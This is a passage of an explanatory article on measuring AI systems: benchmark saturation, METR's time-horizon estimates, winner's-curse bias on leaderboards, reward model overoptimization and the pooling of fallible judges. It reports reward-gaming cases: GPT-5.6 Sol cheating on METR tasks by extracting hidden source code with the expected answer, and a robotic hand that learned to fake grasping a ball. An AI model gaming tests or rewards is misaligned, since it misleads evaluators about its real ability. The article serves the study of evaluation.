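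Chess avoids this problem because programs can play each other. In most other work they can't compete directly, so testers compare their answers with ones that experts have approved. Manheim gives the example of a system that detects cancers no doctor can see on a scan. It is marked wrong for each one unless somebody checks which patients fall ill a year later. If it recommends treatments that doctors would reject, they may never find out that it was right. He accepts that mathematics is different because people can check a proof.

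His examples combine two problems. In the mathematics and programming contests, the answer keys are reliable, but the questions are too easy. The best people and the best systems all score 100%, so the results don't show how much better the systems are. In the chess example, the positions are hard enough, but the grandmasters' grades are wrong wherever the program's analysis goes deeper than theirs. Harder questions would help with the contests, but harder positions would probably make the grandmasters' grades less accurate.

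Expert marks can remain useful after a system passes the experts. The physician in the opening case could still rank systems more accurate than herself because her mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Grandmasters' mistakes are more damaging because a program that improves by finding moves they overlook will lose marks for those moves, as system B did on the yes/no test.

Experts can also learn that they were mistaken. In the physics audit by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers who worked through the questions often agreed with the model rather than the answer key. But a doctor can't verify an unfamiliar treatment by reasoning alone, since a plausible argument for a drug may still be wrong about its effect on patients. Manheim's argument is therefore strongest for work where people can neither follow a proof nor observe the result.

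### How METR ran out of long tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, charts the length of tasks that leading systems can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR gives each system a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the same tasks. It then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time a human expert needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has the same shape as in item response theory, with human working time as the measure of difficulty. METR therefore needs people to write long tasks and spend days completing them.

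In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new tasks made the measurements more precise, and the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and estimated the other 26. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

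Newer systems soon reached the end of the range. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs some tasks that a system can solve and some that it can't to bracket its ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR's interval was 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a horizon of about an hour and an interval of 32 to 106 minutes. When METR added Mythos Preview to the chart in May, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

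With so few failures on long tasks, the details of the calculation start to matter. That March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had a smaller effect on earlier ones (METR, 2026).

### Three results for one system

Cheating caused a much larger discrepancy in June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depends on how METR scores the cheating attempts.

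| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as failure gives a tidier number but may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

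METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of other leading systems on software and research tasks.

### How uncertain the human times are

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly. In a November blog post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%. METR averages only successful human attempts, and accounting for the failed ones raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR hired were faster or slower than usual by about as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

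That last possibility gives some support to Witkin's objection in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long professionals who already know the project would take, since the people it hires start with little context.

The rate of progress is less sensitive to these errors. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, all the horizons are too, and their growth rate stays the same. But the factor would differ between tasks if METR gave its longest tasks to its strongest people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for that.

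The choice of tasks has a larger effect. With the January set, METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the older set. The two estimates also cover slightly different groups of models. METR attributes the change partly to new tasks that probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones.

### How common saturation is

METR's tasks are not unusual in running out. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-based tests. They began with 190 tests from 61 reports by major developers, along with others that researchers often cite. They kept those with clear scoring rules and reasonably current results, then added some to cover neglected types. For each test, they took the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divided it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation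 index is

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the top five models tie and 0.37 when the gap equals one standard error. Akhtar and colleagues called a test highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 tests, 29 met that threshold.

That count depends on an unusual formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous tests from dominating the results. A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, is treated as if it had 14. If the top models score around 95%, the index counts such a test as saturated when the top five are within about 5 points of each other. With all 198 questions in the formula, the limit would be about 1.3 points, so fewer tests would qualify. The order of the tests is more reliable than the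 count. The two versions of the index rank the tests similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but place only 18.3% of them in the same band out of five.

In a regression, a test's age and number of items predicted saturation most consistently. About 43% of tests from the previous two years were saturated, compared with about 55% of those more than five years old, but the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. The result for number of items needs some caution because the formula for the saturation index includes that number, so a larger test gets a lower value even if its top scores are equally far apart.

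Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from keeping test questions private, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to rule out a benefit. Open-ended tests were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests made by experts seemed to take longer to saturate than those made by crowd workers, but the crowd workers' tests were also older.

The index can't show why the leading models have such close scores. They may all have mastered the task, or they may all be stuck on the same hard questions. Akhtar and colleagues use "stagnation" rather than "saturation" for a tie well below the highest possible score, but their index uses the best score so far as the ceiling and doesn't distinguish the two.

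### Whether harder tests solve the problem

People keep building harder tests, and a new test can separate the leading systems again, though often not for long. SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, replaced the easier GLUE, and systems passed SuperGLUE's human baseline within 18 months, according to a study that Esposito and Zhang cite.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update, published on 20 November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The lengths of these longer tasks are estimates, so the top of the range still lacks measured human times.

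AI systems might eventually write the hard tests themselves. In the same update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, but the researchers who scored them considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the human experts who write and judge such tests are not yet easy to replace, at least by the models METR tested.

A harder test also doesn't show how reliable a system is on ordinary work. Suppose a system solves half the items on a very hard medical test, and the tester knows its ability to within 0.2 units. The item response model predicts that the system will get between 0.8% and 1.2% of questions wrong when they are 4.6 units easier. This would be a way to check a claim of 99% accuracy with little testing, but it assumes that a single difficulty scale applies to the system from the very hard questions down to the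 easier ones.

METR's results give a reason to doubt this when difficulty is measured by human working time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human working time poorly predicted which of those tasks the model would fail. A system with similar gaps in its ability could fail certain easy tasks every time, and its score on hard tasks wouldn't reveal those failures.

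To measure reliability directly, testers need large numbers of ordinary tasks. METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, the same number the rule of three requires to certify 99% accuracy. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks would have to be broken. If 2% were, even a perfect system might pass only 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

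Testers can avoid a fixed ceiling by using tasks with no highest score. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release, one of the five tasks was a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, and a better system can cut it further until it reaches the hardware's limit.

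METR used the speedrun to compare people and AI systems by cost, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes. METR calls the budget at which both achieve the same improvement the expenditure horizon, and its estimates for six models ranged from $0 to $3,300. The score has no built-in maximum, but the comparison still depends on knowing how much the human work costs. To estimate this, METR interviewed two of the competition's most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed, which METR calls very uncertain.

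## Choosing the best of several systems by a noisy score

Buyers often choose the system at the top of a leaderboard, and developers often release the version that scored best in testing. The top scorer is usually better than average, but random error has usually raised its score too, so the score tends to overstate its quality. If the systems differ in quality by less than the error in their scores, most of the winner's lead comes from that error.

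### How much of a lead is real

A system's score is its true accuracy plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true accuracies, the variance of the scores is the sum of the two variances. The covariance between score and true accuracy is just the variance of true accuracy, because the errors add nothing to it. Dividing this covariance by the variance of the scores gives the slope of the line that best predicts true accuracy from a score:

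share of a lead that is real = Var(true accuracy)/(Var(true accuracy) + Var(error))

On average, a system that scores one point above the mean of all the systems is truly better than that mean by this fraction of a point. The same fraction applies to one system's lead over another, because taking a difference doubles both variances.

Suppose the true accuracies of ten systems have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.25 + 4), or 2.06 points. The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner should score about 3.2 points above the mean. Only 0.25/4.25, or 6%, of that margin comes from higher true accuracy, which is about 0.2 points. The winner would lead the runner-up by 1.1 points on average, with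 less than 0.1 points of that lead coming from a difference in true accuracy.

Choosing the winner still gains the buyer 0.2 points on average over choosing at random. The truly best system would offer 0.8, and it would be a mistake to expect 3.2.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, which is about business decisions where analysts estimate the value of several options and pick the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because picking the highest estimate favors options the analysts overestimated.

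### Why the curse worsens as systems converge

As leading systems become more alike, their true accuracies vary less, but the measurement error stays about the same. In the table, only the spread of true accuracy changes; there are still ten systems and a 2-point error.

| Standard deviation of true accuracy | Winner's expected lead over the average | Real part of that lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6.9 points | 5.5 points |
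| 2 points | 4.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 1 point | 3.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.25 points | 3.1 points | 0.05 points |

The winner's apparent lead hardly changes in the last three rows, so a reader who sees only the top score can't tell that the real differences have almost disappeared.

Smith and Winkler give an example with three options, each estimated with a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winning estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If each option is better than the next by 1, the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average, and the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time. With gaps of 2, the average overestimate is 0.21 and the analyst picks the best option 92% of the time. These figures are from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which corrects a simulation mistake that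 led them to underestimate how much the overestimate persists as the gaps grow.

The overstatement also grows with the number of candidates. With 100 systems instead of ten, the winner in the opening example would score about 5.2 points above the average, but only 0.3 points of that would be real.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much public leaderboards overstate the performance of the top system. In their snapshot of the programming test SWE-bench Verified, which covers 173 systems and 500 tasks, two systems tied for first with 79.2%. The estimated overstatement was 0.9 points, less than the 1.8-point standard error of either score, partly because all the systems attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error. Across 14 tests, the estimates for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

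The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Comparing the increases with 0.9 points is a little too strict, because selection had probably inflated the previous record too, so some of the overstatement cancels in the difference between the two. Still, an increase this small is weak evidence of a better system.

### Errors that a retest confirms

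Retesting on new items can reveal that a system won by luck. If the buyer in the opening example retests the winner this way and gets an unbiased score, the winner's expected lead falls from 3.2 points to 0.2. But if a judge's preferences favored that system the first time, they may favor it again on the new items.

Suppose half of the error variance comes from the choice of items and half from a judge who likes some systems' writing style better than others'. The winner still scores 3.2 points above the average. Of these, 0.2 points are real, 1.5 are luck with the items and 1.5 come from the judge's taste. A retest with new items and the same judge removes only the luck, leaving an expected lead of 1.7 points. The buyer would conclude that about half of the original lead was real, when only a seventeenth was.

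Unlimited data would not help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an extreme case in which an analyst knows the outcomes at every treatment level between 0 and 1 exactly, but fits a straight line to them. Based on the line, the analyst chooses the maximum level, where the true benefit is zero. Checking the line on a separate half of the data would not reveal the problem. Both halves contain few cases near that level, so the line can be badly wrong there and still be fairly accurate on average.

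### Training against a learned reward

Developers also use scores to train systems, which amounts to selecting among a very large number of possible responses. They often train a reward model to predict which of two responses a person would prefer, then adjust the system to score well on it. The reward model's predictions are imperfect, so a system's score can rise without the system getting better.

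Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how large this effect can get. Human labels were too expensive, so the team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a language model's responses against those smaller models. In one method, best-of-n, the language model writes n responses and the small reward model selects the one it scores highest.

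As n grew, the true quality of the chosen responses (as the large model scored it) first rose and then fell. A simple formula fitted the results:

gain in true quality = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the responses from those of the original system, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

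The optimizer's curse alone can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derived the same formula for the real share of a lead, and that share is always positive when errors are independent and normally distributed. A higher score should therefore always mean higher true quality on average, even if the gain is small. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to how reward models behave on responses unlike their training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model might keep favoring longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps.

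Those experiments used GPT-3 models, which are now obsolete, and did not establish how the gain depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit. If the true quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, training on M comparisons can raise average quality by at most

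σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K, which equals d² in the earlier formula, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far training moves the system's responses from where they started. The share of responses relevant to a given prompt is p. The second limit holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, about 2pM of them relevant. The best anyone can do with the data is pick the best of those relevant responses, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows only as the square root of the logarithm of their number.

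Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The best achievable gain followed √(ln M) closely, though ln M without the square root fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the square-root law is right, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion.

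The pattern held when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiment doesn't show what happens when labelers all make the same mistake, because both studies treat the large model's preferences as the truth. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned to look as if it were grasping a ball when it wasn't. More comparisons from the same people would have reinforced that behavior.

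### Improvement loops that reuse one test

Some AI systems now improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions or tools and keeping those that raise their score on a small test. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had small Qwen models write four candidate revisions of their own instructions in each round. The loop kept the highest-scoring candidate if it beat the current version. Every round used the same test questions, and Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 separate questions.

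The final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. The overstatement also appeared in two existing tools for optimizing instructions, reaching 26 points in GEPA and 7 points in MIPROv2 with 16 questions.

Selection in these loops can make a system worse as well as overstate its quality. After the first rewrite, only 4% to 39% of the candidates were real improvements. If a change lowers accuracy by one point and the measured change has a standard error of one point, it will look like an improvement 16% of the time. The average apparent gain in those cases is half a point. Even with fresh questions every round, a loop could therefore keep showing gains while the system's accuracy fell.

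Reusing the questions may partly prevent this. If a version scored well on those questions by luck, the next candidate has a high score to beat, so the loop accepts fewer harmful changes, though it may also reject some good ones. Hu and Tang found results consistent with this but did not isolate the cause.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can exploit the same effect on a public leaderboard by testing many versions of a system and publishing only the best score. Chatbot Arena is a website where users compare anonymous responses from two systems and vote for the better one. It converts the votes into scores, and a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of direct comparisons.

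*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models on Chatbot Arena without having to publish the results. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions raised the expected score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions. The team, led by researchers at Cohere, a company that also submits models, then tried submitting multiple versions to Chatbot Arena itself. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

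The leaderboard's operator, Arena, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the site. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and said the bias fades as new users vote. Arena also said that any developer may test privately, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that the identical copies' scores had overlapping confidence intervals.

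Arena is right about the intervals, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who publishes the better of two identical systems' scores benefits from that kind of chance difference. The copies' scores had standard errors of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical systems measured that imprecisely would be expected to score a little over 20 points too high. Arena's figure of 11 points for 50 versions is plausible if each version gets more votes. Its objection to the simulation is also fair, because some of the simulated gain came from finding versions that really were better, which is a legitimate use of a test.

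Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes came in. If the site pools those votes with 3,000 earlier ones, about three fifths of the bias will remain when it removes the label. Singh and colleagues would instead require developers to publish every score. Readers could then see how many versions a developer had tried and estimate the bias.

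New votes can't remove a bias in voters' taste. The software developer Simon Willison noted in his account of the dispute that answers tend to do better if they have bulleted lists or are a particular length. A developer who picks the favorite of 27 versions may be picking the one whose formatting voters like best, and later voters will probably like it too. Singh and colleagues also found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a model as judge and has only 500 questions, so the size of the gain may not carry over to the site.

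### Correcting the winner's score

The simplest remedy is to retest the winner on items that played no part in choosing it. Hu and Tang found that retesting on 64 held-out questions removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A retest corrects the winner's score but doesn't show whether another system would have been better. If developers retest several candidates and publish the best result, they are selecting again and need another set of items.

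Testers who can't retest can shrink each system's score toward the average by multiplying its lead over the average by the real share. In the opening example, this reduces a 3.2-point lead to 0.2 points. Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian version of this correction. Hu and Tang found that, on 16-question tests, it brought the average measured advantage of winning candidates to within 0.6 points of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without the correction.

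But to calculate the share, testers need to know how much the systems really differ. They can estimate this by subtracting the error variance from the variance of the scores, but with ten scores the estimate is very rough. In the opening example, the estimated variance of true accuracy would be 0.25 with a standard error of 2.0, so testers could not tell a true standard deviation of 0.5 points from one of zero or 1.5. Shrinkage also leaves the ranking unchanged when all scores have the same error, and it underestimates a system that really is far ahead.

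Xu and colleagues estimated the overstatement by resampling the test's tasks. For SWE-bench Verified, they repeatedly drew 268 tasks from the 500, with repeats allowed, and ranked the systems again on each sample. They recorded how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test, then scaled down the average excess to allow for the smaller samples. To check the method, they ranked systems on half of a test's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

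The same resampling shows which systems the test can't separate. The two leaders on SWE-bench Verified came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the new rankings, and the third system in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues therefore report tiers instead of exact ranks, with 13 systems in the top tier. Systems in the same tier may differ in quality, and a buyer has to choose one, perhaps by price.

Resampling can't detect an error that affects every sample. For example, a system that passes the flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified because it remembers the published fixes would keep that advantage in every resampled ranking. Shrinkage that accounts only for sampling error has the same weakness, and so does a retest with the same kind of answer key or the same judge. To expose such an advantage, testers need a second evaluation whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

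## Getting more precision out of imperfect measurements

Engineers regularly measure details finer than their instruments' own error, which a strict reading of the resolution limit would rule out. For example, they can measure a mirror against a reference surface that is no more accurate than the mirror, and work out the errors of both. A panel of fallible judges can likewise be more accurate than any of its members. Both methods depend on how the errors are related, and a panel helps less when its judges make the same mistakes, as they tend to.

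### Calibrating three flats against each other

According to the Center for Freeform Optics' *Testing*, the usual hierarchy of standards for optical surfaces ends at national measurement institutes, which cover only a limited range of sizes and shapes. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys techniques for measuring parts accurately without any externally calibrated object.

One such technique is the three-flat test. An optical flat is a disc with one face polished as flat as possible. An interferometer uses light waves to compare two flats placed face to face, and its reading at each point is the sum of the two surfaces' deviations from a perfect plane. One reading can't show which flat is at fault. A third flat makes three pairs, which give three equations:

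AB = A + B, AC = A + C, BC = B + C

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves 2A, so

A = (AB + AC − BC)/2

If the readings at some point are 6, 16 and 2 nanometers, then A deviates by 10 nanometers, B by −4 and C by 6. The engineer has measured all three flats, although none of them was known to be accurate.

Wyant's slides *Absolute Testing* show results from a similar test of a spherical mirror. A single measurement gave a typical error of 0.014 wavelengths, which combined the errors of the mirror and the interferometer. Further measurements, with the mirror rotated half a turn and with a flat at the focus, separated the two. The mirror's error was 0.011 wavelengths and that of the interferometer's reference was 0.010. The test therefore revealed an error in the mirror about as large as the instrument's own.

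The equations assume that A is the same in AB and AC, so remounting the flat must not bend it. They also hold only along the vertical line through the center, because turning a flat over to face another swaps its left and right sides and leaves only the points on that line in place. Wyant adds a fourth measurement, with one flat rotated by half a turn, to solve for the horizontal line. *Three-Flat Test Solutions based on Simple Mirror Symmetry* (Griesmann, 2006) describes solutions for circular flats, splitting each surface into a part that is symmetric about the vertical line and a part that is antisymmetric.

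Random errors in the readings do little harm. If each reading has an independent standard error of 1 nanometer, the result for A has a standard error of 0.87 nanometers. A constant error can't be detected from the readings. If the interferometer adds 2 nanometers to every reading, all three flats come out 1 nanometer too high.

### Errors that comparisons can't reveal

Angles can be calibrated in a similar way because the angles around a point add up to 360 degrees. Estler's *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (1998) describes how to compare each segment of a divided circle with a reference angle of unknown size. Suppose a circle's three segments measure 2, 5 and −1 arcseconds more than the reference. The differences add up to 6 arcseconds and the segments to 360 degrees, so the reference is 2 arcseconds less than 120 degrees. The segments are therefore 120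 degrees plus 0, 3 and −3 arcseconds.

In another version, the engineer compares two unknown circles with each other. Adding the same amount to every segment of both circles would leave every measured difference unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't determine the segments' sizes. The engineer also needs the rule that each circle's segments add up to 360 degrees.

Even that rule can't reveal a scale error. If the instrument measures all the small differences as 1% too large, every correction is also 1% too large, and the corrections still add up to zero. Estler concludes that the accuracy of the small-angle instrument limits the result, even though the method needs no calibrated reference angle.

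Comparisons between judges have the same weakness. They show where judges differ, but they can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Testers also have no equivalent of the 360-degree rule for working out how many answers should be right.

### How pooling reduces error

If judges make independent mistakes, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. Three judges who are each right 80% of the time reach the right majority verdict 89.6% of the time, because all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time.

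| Independent judges | Each 80% accurate | Each 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |

Condorcet showed in 1785 that adding more judges brings the majority verdict as close to certainty as anyone wants, as long as the judges are independent and better than chance. Three physicians like the one in the opening case could label answers by majority vote with an error rate of 0.7%, low enough for their labels to help certify a system at 99%.

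Shared mistakes weaken the effect. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is c, averaging k judges reduces the variance of the error to

c + (1 − c)/k

of one judge's. At a correlation of 0.3, three judges leave 53% of the variance, ten leave 37%, and no number of judges can leave less than 30%. A panel of any size is therefore worth at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent judges.

That figure describes variance and doesn't determine how accurate the majority will be. Suppose every judge is 80% accurate and the correlation is 0.3. This could happen if all the judges miss the same 7% of questions and each independently misses 14% of the rest. A very large panel would then be right 93% of the time. It could also happen if each judge independently has a 44% chance of missing each of the hardest 45% of questions and never misses the others. The majority of a very large panel would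 then be right every time. A large panel's accuracy depends mostly on how many questions mislead most of its members.

A misunderstanding can easily mislead most of a panel. eBay's *A Surprising Pitfall of Human Judgement and How to Correct It* gives the example of people checking whether something contains a pet. If most of them are unclear about what counts as a pet, adding voters won't help much.

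### Pooled language models in practice

Panels of language models fall well short of what independent judges would achieve. On 1,000 of the sentence pairs in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the majority vote of nine models was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

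In the same comparison, ten labels from human annotators were worth about 4 to 6 independent labels, while those from the nine models were worth 2.2 to 2.5. But the comparison favors people, because the study took the majority answer of 100 annotators as the truth. If most people made the same mistake, it counted as correct, and a model that avoided it was marked wrong.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses with a known better one. The models were right 92% of the time on average. If their errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was right only 93.3% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.68), so the three were equivalent to about 1.4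 independent judges. Using frontier models from different companies didn't help, since their errors were about as correlated as those of three Google Gemini models.

Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because the small models made different mistakes. But they also made many more mistakes, so the panel's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, still below that of the three frontier models alone.

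### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Testers can sometimes estimate each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree. Suppose three judges answer yes/no questions, their mistakes are independent, and each is as accurate when the right answer is yes as when it is no. Define a judge's edge as twice the accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfection gives 1. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra shows that twice their agreement rate minus one is the product of their edges. Writing AB for that number,

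(edge of A)² = AB × AC/BC

This is the three-flat formula with multiplication in place of addition. If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the pairwise products of their edges are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. A's edge is then 0.8, so its accuracy is 90%. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

Judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other as often as judges with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, so the tester also has to assume that most judges are better than chance.

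In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a more general method for any number of judges and possible answers. It starts by treating the majority answer to each question as true. It then builds a table for each judge that shows how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is true. It uses these tables to recalculate how likely each answer to each question is to be true, giving more weight to judges who seem more accurate. It then rebuilds the tables from the new probabilities and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

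The weights can overturn a majority. Suppose the method finds that one judge is 90% accurate and two others are 70% accurate, and the other two disagree with the first on a yes/no question. If yes and no are equally common, the first judge is right 62% of the time in such cases.

Like the three-judge formula, the Dawid–Skene method assumes that judges make mistakes independently for a given true answer. When judges share mistakes, the accuracy estimates are too high. Three judges who are each 80% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.3, agree in pairs on 77.6% of yes/no questions, and the formula estimates their accuracy at 87%. The tester can't detect this overestimate from the three agreement rates alone, because independent judges who are 87% accurate would produce the same rates.

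In the experiment with nine models, the Dawid–Skene method was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On its best dataset, it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, about a tenth of the gain that independent judges would have achieved. Weighting the models by their measured accuracy, which requires true labels, did no better, because weights can't correct a mistake that nearly all the models make.

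### Bounds that allow for shared mistakes

Testers who can't assume independence may still be able to show that a system is more accurate than the people who label its test. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) derive an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's. If the model's lower limit is above the annotators' upper limit, the model must be more accurate than the average annotator. The method applies to questions with one right answer from a fixed set, and it doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

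The upper limit comes from how often annotators agree. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their agreement rate is at least the share of questions that both get right. Xu and colleagues assume that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on the questions another annotator gets right. The share that both get right is then at least the product of their accuracies. If both have accuracy p, their agreement rate is at least p², so

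p ≤ √(agreement rate)

Annotators who agree on 81% of questions can be right at most 90% of the time on average. Agreement between annotators limits only their own accuracy, although researchers have often treated it as a ceiling on how well a model can do.

The limit still holds when annotators share mistakes, because shared mistakes make them agree more often, which raises the limit and makes it harder for a model to exceed. The assumption can fail when annotators have complementary skills. For example, two specialists might each be right on every question in their own half of a yes/no test and on half of the questions in the other specialist's half. Each is right 75% of the time, but they agree on only 50% of questions, so the formula would wrongly limit them to 71%.

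The lower limit comes from how often the model agrees with the annotators' pooled label, such as their majority vote. Some of that agreement may consist of shared mistakes. The model may also be right on questions where the pooled label is wrong, and it gets no credit for those. Its true accuracy is

agreement − (share where both give the same wrong answer) + (share where only the model is right)

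Xu and colleagues assume that when the pooled label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as any particular wrong one. The last term is then at least as large as the one before it, so the model's true accuracy is at least its agreement rate, which is its ordinary score against human labels. Without this assumption, the tester can certify only that accuracy is at least the score minus the key's error rate.

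### Tests with known answers

Xu and colleagues tried the method on two tasks with computer-generated images, for which the right answers were known. One task was to pick the most common of three colors in an image of 20 to 40 objects, and the other was to pick the most common of five shapes. Ten crowd workers labeled 100 images for each task. The team also trained a stronger model on 512 images and a weaker one on 128.

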